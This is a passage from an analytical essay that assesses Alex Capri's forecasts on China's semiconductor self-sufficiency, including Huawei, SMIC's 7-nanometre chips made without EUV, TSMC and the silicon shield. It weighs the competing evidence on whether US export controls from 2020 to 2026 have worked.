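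Comparing 6% with 70% may exaggerate the gap, because the 6% excludes foreign-owned factories in China. Including them would have raised it to about 16%. Progress was slow by either measure. IC Insights estimated that the share made by Chinese-owned companies rose from 4.2% in 2018 to 6.6% in 2021. At that pace they would need about eighty more years to reach 70%. This projection is crude, since new factories can raise output suddenly, but it makes Capri's "decades" seem reasonable. In January 2021 IC Insights forecast that China would make only 19.4% of its chips in 2025, even with foreign-owned factories included.

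Beijing's method, according to Capri, was to copy every step of the value chain. Planners designated Chinese "mirror" companies to replace foreign suppliers. He reproduces four pairs from the newspaper *Nikkei Asia*:

| American company | Chinese "mirror" | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Micron | Yangtze Memory (YMTC) | Memory chips |
| Applied Materials | Naura | Production equipment |
| Lam Research | AMEC | Etching machines |
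| Applied Materials | Hwatsing | Polishing equipment |

None of these companies makes design software or lithography machines, where China's dependence was greatest. The list also overstates how closely the companies matched. It gives DRAM as the product YMTC would replace, but YMTC made NAND flash.

YMTC was still Capri's best example of real progress. It was mass-producing flash chips with 64 and 128 layers of memory cells, and state support let it undercut its competitors. Catching up was easier in flash because manufacturers could add capacity by stacking more layers instead of shrinking each feature. Capri's table of memory factories in China lists YMTC, Intel and Samsung all at 30 nanometres.

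Capri is less consistent about what this achievement meant, calling YMTC's chips "state-of-the-art" in one passage and China's memory production "trailing-edge" in another. He also suggests that Intel sold its flash factory in Dalian in October 2020 because it expected a glut, but the buyer, SK Hynix, was an established memory maker that would have faced the same glut. He argues more convincingly that YMTC could keep growing only if it avoided being put on the Entity List, as Huawei had been.

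### Why money could not quickly buy know-how

Capri thought China's lack of experience would be harder to overcome than its lack of money. Making advanced chips takes more than 50 types of specialised equipment and more than 150 specialised materials. A 5-nanometre chip has at least 130 million transistors per square millimetre, and the factory must make such chips in large quantities with almost no errors. TSMC, Samsung and Intel had learned how to do this through decades of trial and error. They were also still improving, so a Chinese company that reached their current level would remain behind.

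Economic research supports part of this argument. Bown cites a study by Irwin and Klenow of 32 memory chip makers between 1974 and 1992. On average, the cost of making a chip fell by 20% each time cumulative output doubled. Suppose a newcomer has made one-sixteenth as many chips as the leader. It is four doublings behind, so the leader's cost as a share of the newcomer's is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41

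The newcomer therefore pays about 2.4 times as much per chip. A government can cover the newcomer's losses while it learns, as Beijing did for YMTC, but the newcomer cannot make chips if other countries refuse to sell it the machines.

The same study also found that some of the learning spread to companies in other countries, which is a reason for doubt. Skilled employees can take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and TSMC accused SMIC of acquiring its trade secrets partly by hiring its staff. TSMC won a case against SMIC in California in 2009. Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese companies had caught up with American leaders before, though not while Washington was restricting their access to equipment. Capri was right that China could not close the gap quickly, but "near-impossible" was too strong for the long run. In May 2026 the gap between TSMC and Huawei's manufacturing with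 SMIC was about five years, according to Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026).

### TSMC's investments and the silicon shield

TSMC's investment plans seemed to confirm that China would not get the newest technology from abroad. In 2021 the company committed $2.87 billion to expanding its Nanjing factory to make 28-nanometre chips, while its planned Arizona factory would start with more advanced 5-nanometre chips. Capri saw this as evidence that TSMC was "bending to the will of Washington". TSMC had announced the Arizona factory hours before the May 2020 rule, and Capri told Fortune (2020) that the factory was "a concession" to gain political influence in the United States.

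Politics in Washington does not fully explain the contrast. Chinese carmakers needed large numbers of 28-nanometre chips, as Capri notes. Taiwan also restricted its chip companies' investments in China because it feared losing its technology and security. Capri overstates how firm the Arizona plans were. He writes that the site "will" eventually make 3-nanometre or even 2-nanometre chips, but a week earlier he had listed the 2-nanometre plant as "under discussion".

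TSMC kept its most advanced work in Taiwan, which some observers thought made the island safer. According to the "silicon shield" theory, China will not attack Taiwan, and the United States will defend it, because both need chips that a war would cut off. Capri calls this a "false assumption". He argues that political ambition could outweigh economic cost, and points to speculation that President Xi Jinping wanted unification as his legacy. Fortune reported that Chinese fighter jets entered Taiwan's airspace eight times in June 2020, shortly after TSMC agreed to stop supplying Huawei.

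Capri shows that the shield could fail, but it could still make war less likely by giving China more to lose from an attack. He also cites drought, power cuts and the pandemic in Taiwan, which are good reasons to build factories elsewhere but have no bearing on whether chips deter China. The American controls are more relevant, because once TSMC could no longer supply Huawei, China had less to lose from the destruction of TSMC's factories. If Arizona replaced some of Taiwan's production, the United States would have less to lose too. Capri's proposals to reduce dependence on Taiwan could therefore weaken whatever protection that dependence provides.

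### Run faster or trip the rival

Capri compared the contest to a horse race in which Washington can help its own horse run faster or slow down its opponent's. American chip companies preferred the first approach because they feared that export controls would lose them Chinese customers. Capri shared their concern but thought Washington would inevitably do both.

The two approaches can conflict because sales to China helped pay for American research. Chinese device makers provided more than a fifth of the American industry's revenue, according to Bown. The immediate losses were much smaller than that share. SEMI, the equipment makers' trade association, said the May 2020 rule had already cost $17 million in sales to customers unrelated to Huawei, about 0.1% of what Applied Materials alone earned in a year. China bought more American chips and equipment in 2020, partly to stockpile them. The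 larger risk was the gradual "de-Americanization" that Capri had predicted, which sales figures from 2020 could not measure.

Bown suggests that Washington could have reduced the conflict by letting American companies sell all but their most sophisticated chips to China while restricting equipment and design software. The companies would have kept much of their revenue, and Chinese manufacturers would have struggled to make advanced chips of their own. Bown doubts whether such a policy could have lasted during a political conflict, and it would also have given Beijing another reason to replace American suppliers. Still, his proposal shows that the effect of "tripping" a rival depends on which products a government restricts, a distinction Capri's comparison leaves out.

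### Bown's account of how the chip war began

Capri and Bown agree that the industry disliked the controls but explain them differently. Capri sees them as part of a backlash against decades of Chinese subsidies and forced technology transfer. Bown writes that the government drew a reluctant industry into a dispute over telecoms security. In the 1980s American chip companies had demanded action against Japan. By 2018 they relied on foreign factories and customers, and opposed Washington's 25% tariff on chips from China even though they shared some of its complaints about Chinese policy.

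Bown also explains that Washington used chips against Huawei because the United States had no major manufacturer of 5G base stations to support as an alternative, but American companies supplied equipment and software that foreign chipmakers needed. Officials restricted chip sales in 2019, found that Huawei could buy elsewhere, and then extended the controls to foreign factories. This sequence looks more like improvisation than the deliberate strategy that Capri's term "techno-nationalism" implies.

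The accounts are partly compatible. Chinese industrial policy helps to explain why officials in Washington were suspicious of Huawei, while Bown better explains the timing and form of the controls. He also points out that China promised to buy more American goods, including chips and chipmaking equipment, under the phase one trade deal of 2020, just as Washington was restricting sales to the Chinese companies most likely to buy them. This contradiction is hard to fit into a single national strategy.

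## 2022 to 2026: wider controls, Chinese advances and the foundation's later work

The 2020 rule cut off Huawei and its affiliates, but on 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted advanced chip technology for China as a whole. Gregory Allen, in CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, called this "a genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations". American companies such as Nvidia and AMD could no longer sell their best artificial intelligence (AI) chips to Chinese customers. According to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, Washington also wanted to keep design software and chipmaking equipment from Chinese chip companies, and Western components from Chinese toolmakers. It tightened the rules in October 2023 and December 2024.

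William Reinsch and Emily Benson, trade specialists at CSIS, explained the change in policy in the Hinrich Foundation's *Chipping away at global semiconductor supply chains* (2023). For almost thirty years Washington had tried to keep its adversaries one or two generations behind by controlling each new technology as it appeared and releasing an older one. American companies could sell the older product to China and spend the revenue on research, while Chinese companies had less reason to develop their own. The October 2022 rules replaced this moving limit with a fixed one. As chips improve, more of them cross the limit, so lost sales and enforcement work grow.

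### What the foundation published after 2021

The foundation's later work on chips consists mostly of shorter pieces by several authors. Two of these pieces disagreed about the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which provided $54.2 billion, mainly for the American chip industry. *CHIPS on the table* (2022) presented the ring-fencing of chip factories as bad economics and a symptom of crisis in the rules-based trading order. *CHIPS as usual* defended the law, arguing that America had once grown rich through industrial policy. The foundation listed both in its compilation *Techno-nationalism and its impact on geopolitics and trade* (2023), where it also wrote that China's industrial policies had been "producing successful outcomes". Capri had been more doubtful about chips in 2021, when he thought money could not quickly buy know-how.

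Reinsch and Benson expected the 2022 controls to cost American chip companies little at first but equipment makers a lot. They thought the controls would "almost certainly" speed up China's own development and might add to its overcapacity in older chips. They were less sure that other countries would design American technology out of their products. Like Capri, they cited communications satellites, where the American share of the world market fell from 75% to 25% in a few years. But they thought no country could yet make chips or equipment entirely without American technology, which Capri had not acknowledged in his account of "de-Americanization".

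In 2024 the foundation seems to have published little on chips apart from a reading list, *The debate over overcapacity*. Capri's 544-page book *Techno-Nationalism*, which draws largely on research the foundation had commissioned, came out that September. His work had by then moved well beyond chips. In the foundation's invitation to the book launch, the editor who had worked with him there since July 2022 names papers on data, satellites, data centres, undersea cables and AI.

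The book treats technology as a source of national power in general. The Asian Century Institute summarises Capri as arguing that techno-nationalism has replaced the neoliberal globalisation of 1990 to 2010, and that technology policy must also deal with disinformation and "narrative wars". His 2020 definition already included social stability, but it now covers much more. This makes the book's thesis harder to test than the claims in the chip papers, which were about particular companies, machines and targets.

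The foundation's latest substantial paper on chips appears to be *Understanding how China secured its chip stack* (April 2025), by Nate Picarsic and Emily de La Bruyère of the consultancy Horizon Advisory. While Capri had asked where China depended on foreigners, they look for places where foreigners depend on China, and point to testing, packaging and raw materials such as gallium, germanium and the rare earths. They argue that Beijing is competing for the whole value chain, including low-margin steps that others neglect. It also favours chips made of gallium nitride or silicon carbide, which handle higher voltages and temperatures than silicon and suit electric cars and data centres.

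Capri wanted larger and longer-lasting subsidies for American factories, while Picarsic and de La Bruyère consider the problem too big for subsidies and want tariffs and import restrictions that make dependence on China more expensive. This is an odd recommendation for the foundation to publish, since it says tariffs are harmful, though the views are the authors' own.

Later figures support part of their case. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*, puts China's share of the equipment and materials supplied to American chipmakers at just over 5%, but its share of the rare earths needed for chips at about 90%. The low overall share offers little protection if a factory loses a material it cannot run without.

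### How SMIC made a 7-nanometre chip without EUV

In August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 5G processor that HiSilicon had designed and SMIC had made at 7 nanometres. CSIS described the launch as Huawei's return to a business that American controls had effectively forced it out of. SMIC still had no EUV machine, so it used deep ultraviolet immersion scanners, which print coarser patterns.

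The wavelength of the light limits how fine a pattern a scanner can print in one exposure. Engineers measure this by the half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next. In theory the smallest half-pitch is a quarter of the wavelength divided by the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics collect. For an immersion scanner and a standard EUV machine, the limits are:

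Immersion: 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 = 36 nanometres

EUV: 0.25 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 = 10 nanometres

The densest wiring in a typical 7-nanometre process has a half-pitch of about 20 nanometres, which is too fine for a single immersion exposure. A factory can instead print and etch every second line, then use another mask (the stencil that carries the pattern) to print the lines in between. It can also print widely spaced lines, coat their sides with a thin film and remove the original lines, which leaves two lines of film for each one printed. Repeating these steps doubles the number of lines again.

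Each repetition adds steps that an EUV machine would make unnecessary. The wafer spends longer in the factory, so the same equipment produces fewer wafers, and every additional mask must line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres. Errors also accumulate. Suppose a process needs 30 extra steps, and each one spares 99.5% of the chips:

0.995³⁰ = 0.86

The extra steps then ruin 14% of the chips, and customers must pay for these as well as for the machine time. Analysts disagreed in 2023 about whether SMIC could make such chips profitably. CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip* expressed doubts, while SemiAnalysis's *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* rated SMIC's yield as good and found that the processor's small cores performed about as well as those in a 2022 Qualcomm chip. SMIC does not publish its yields, so outsiders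 have to infer them.

TSMC had used the same method in 2018, when it began 7-nanometre production with deep ultraviolet machines, so Capri could have known in 2020 that this node did not require EUV.

SMIC could also buy the scanners legally. According to War on the Rocks, the Netherlands and Japan agreed in January 2023 to restrict exports of advanced chipmaking equipment, but Japan's rules took effect only in July and the Dutch limits on 1 January 2024. This gave Chinese companies almost a year to buy. Fuller (2023) wrote in *Tech War or Phony War?* that American officials were also generous with equipment licences, and thought this was why the controls had set back advanced chipmaking less than people expected.

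### American policy since 2025

The Trump administration has changed its policy on chip sales several times. In April 2025 it banned the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. It reversed the ban in July and began issuing licences in August, after Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. ITIF complained in *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025) that nobody could tell whether the aim was to bargain with Beijing, raise money or preserve America's lead. By February 2026 the government had also decided to allow sales of the more powerful H200. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who supports tight controls, noted that the official policy was still to withhold Nvidia's most advanced generation, Blackwell.

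This partly restored the moving limit that Reinsch and Benson had described. The research firm Rhodium Group doubted in *Back to the Future* that it would work a second time, arguing that Beijing now wanted to replace American chips and would not let its companies become dependent on them again.

Washington tightened other rules in November 2026. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, calls the new rule the biggest tightening of Trump's second term. The rule closes a loophole in the earlier controls by stopping Chinese AI developers from renting American computing power in overseas data centres. It also requires licences for five countries from which chips often reach China, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign foundries. At the start of December, Chinese companies could still buy some H200 chips under licence, but had lost a legal way to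 use better ones abroad.

### China's position in 2026

SMIC has grown much faster than China's overall chip self-sufficiency, which was still only about 18% in 2025. DW reports that the company had record revenue of $9.3 billion that year. This equals 5.1% of China's $183 billion chip market, up from 2.1% in 2018. Both percentages slightly overstate SMIC's share of supply within China because it also has foreign customers.

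Such measurements depend on what counts as Chinese. Ding (2023), in *Measuring China's Technological Self-Reliance Drive*, warns that a growing "gray zone" between domestic and foreign companies makes progress hard to assess. For example, the output of a Chinese-owned factory that runs on Dutch and American machines counts as domestic, although a foreign government can stop the supply of new machines and spare parts. According to Chinascope's *China Targets Raising Semiconductor Self-Sufficiency to 80 Percent*, executives from SMIC, YMTC and the toolmaker Naura have proposed a roadmap to 80% self-sufficiency within five years and to 7-nanometre production lines that use only Chinese equipment. If they mean 80% of the market by value, the rate would have to rise by about 12 percentage points a year, compared with less than half a point a year from 2018 to 2025.

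The second goal shows where China still lags. SMIC had already made 7-nanometre chips with foreign machines, so the executives were trying to reproduce the process without them. Lithography remains the hardest part. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, which had hoped to sell a 28-nanometre machine by the end of 2023, is still far behind ASML. In design software, CSIS argues that restrictions like the licence requirement Washington imposed from May to July 2025 lead Chinese companies to develop their own programs.

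Huawei has moved from designing chips to organising much of China's chip industry. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, calls it the "central force" in the state's effort to develop domestic chips. In *The Chip War with China Is Failing* (2026), the commentator Imran Khalid writes that Huawei is building factories in Shenzhen and aims to make 7-nanometre chips there on a commercial scale as early as 2026. Many of the main components in Huawei's AI chips came from TSMC, so those chips are weaker evidence of independence from foreign suppliers.

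China is strongest in older chips. Sarah Stewart (2025) told a US congressional commission that China had taken the lead in world production at 28 nanometres and above. Chinese companies planned 55% of the world's new capacity for such chips, according to Rhodium Group's *Thin Ice*. Export controls help explain this. Analysts told Fortune (2024) that manufacturers who could not get the tools for advanced chips had invested in older ones.

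### Testing the earlier forecasts

| Earlier judgment | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| China cannot make leading-edge chips without EUV | SMIC made 7-nanometre chips by 2023, when TSMC was making 3-nanometre chips | Right about the frontier, wrong about 7 nanometres |
| Self-sufficiency of 70% may be decades away | About 18% in 2025, the target year | Target missed; "decades" still open |
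| Sanctions have crippled Huawei | Huawei returned to 5G phones after about three years | Wrong as a lasting verdict |
| Chinese memory makers will cause a glut | Shortages of DRAM in 2026 | Not borne out so far |
| Controls will hand markets to Chinese firms | Gains in AI chips, tools and older chips | Largely right, but slower for tools |

The result on EUV depends on whether "leading-edge" means a fixed node or the best available at the time. SMIC reached 7 nanometres, the most advanced node in January 2020, within four years of that date, but more advanced nodes were available by then.

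Many commentators outside the foundation shared the verdict on Huawei. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) collects descriptions of the company as "crippled", "kneecapped" and "decimated". These were fair for its phone business in 2020 and 2021. But commentators treated losing a supplier as if it meant losing the company's engineers, and HiSilicon still had the people to design a new processor once SMIC could make it.

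Capri's fear of a memory glut has proved the least accurate of his predictions. Memory prices did collapse in 2022 and 2023, but mainly because demand for phones and computers fell after the pandemic. AI has since increased demand, and the market reports listed beside TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* cover shortages of DRAM and NOR flash, another kind of memory. ChangXin, now known as CXMT, has benefited. MERICS (2026) reports that it raised $9.8 billion in July 2026 and became China's largest listed company. New factories could still produce a surplus when demand weakens. CSIS's *China’s Mature Semiconductor Overcapacity* found no agreement among experts in 2024 about whether overcapacity in older logic chips was a threat.

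Capri had also argued that YMTC could keep growing only if it stayed off the Entity List. Washington listed it in December 2022. China-US Focus reports that YMTC halted its expansion and cancelled up to 70% of its orders from Naura in the four months after the October rules. But MERICS now expects the company to follow CXMT in raising money from investors.

### The dispute over whether controls work

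YMTC's cancelled orders support the view that the controls delayed China. The cuts hurt a Chinese toolmaker as well as YMTC, because a factory that lacks one essential foreign machine has no use for the domestic machines around it. Shortages of "bottleneck equipment" also delayed SMIC's $7.6 billion Beijing factory for 28-nanometre chips. Supporters of controls can also attribute China's successes to failures of enforcement, since SMIC bought its scanners before the Dutch limits began and Huawei got AI components from TSMC by deception. McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, told Congress that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment are among Washington's most powerful tools. On this view, the sensible response to the Mate 60 Pro was to close the gaps in the controls.

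Critics reply that the controls gave Chinese toolmakers the customers they needed to improve. Chinese chipmakers had preferred foreign tools because they worked better, but once foreign supply became unreliable, they had reason to buy Chinese tools as insurance. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that this shift to domestic suppliers was the controls' "principal effect", and adds that Beijing has reportedly told companies to buy domestic products even where foreign ones are better. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* names Huawei as the main winner because the controls protected it from foreign competition. Hale's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (September 2026) reports on a study that reached a similar conclusion.

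The critics can also point to American losses. According to Lawfare, Federal Reserve researchers found that the controls reduced the market value of American companies by more than $150 billion and that Chinese customers turned to other suppliers. The fall in market value reflects investors' expectations and does not measure lost sales or research, but it supports Capri's argument that American companies would lose business because of controls.

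Neither side can observe what China would have done without the controls. Beijing had planned for independence in chips since at least 2006 and had run its main chip investment fund since 2014, so some of the substitution would have happened anyway. The two accounts are compatible, because one concerns the most advanced chips and the other concerns who supplies the rest. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) accepts parts of both. He argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and recommends a few targeted restrictions and sustained investment in American innovation. This is close to Capri's view that Washington would have to advance its own technology faster as well as hinder China's.

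How much a delay matters depends partly on how quickly AI advances. Anthropic and others argue that AI systems may soon be able to build their own successors, which could give the country with the most computing power a decisive lead. A delay of a few years would then matter a great deal. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang and his allies expect more gradual progress and would rather keep China buying American chips.

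Rhodium Group estimated what each policy would mean for computing power. Its figures for 2030 show how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies:

| American policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and supervised access | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement gives the larger American lead in both columns. But this comparison assumes that American policy does not affect how fast Chinese production grows, and the two sides disagree about that. If sales kept Chinese production slow and strict enforcement made it grow quickly, the lead would be fivefold under either policy. Oxford Economics' *US chip exports unlikely to derail China's local production push* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that sales would keep production slow, because it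 forecasts that Beijing will continue to pursue self-sufficiency even if Chinese companies can buy the H200. In that case, selling the chips would add to China's computing power without making it more dependent on the United States.
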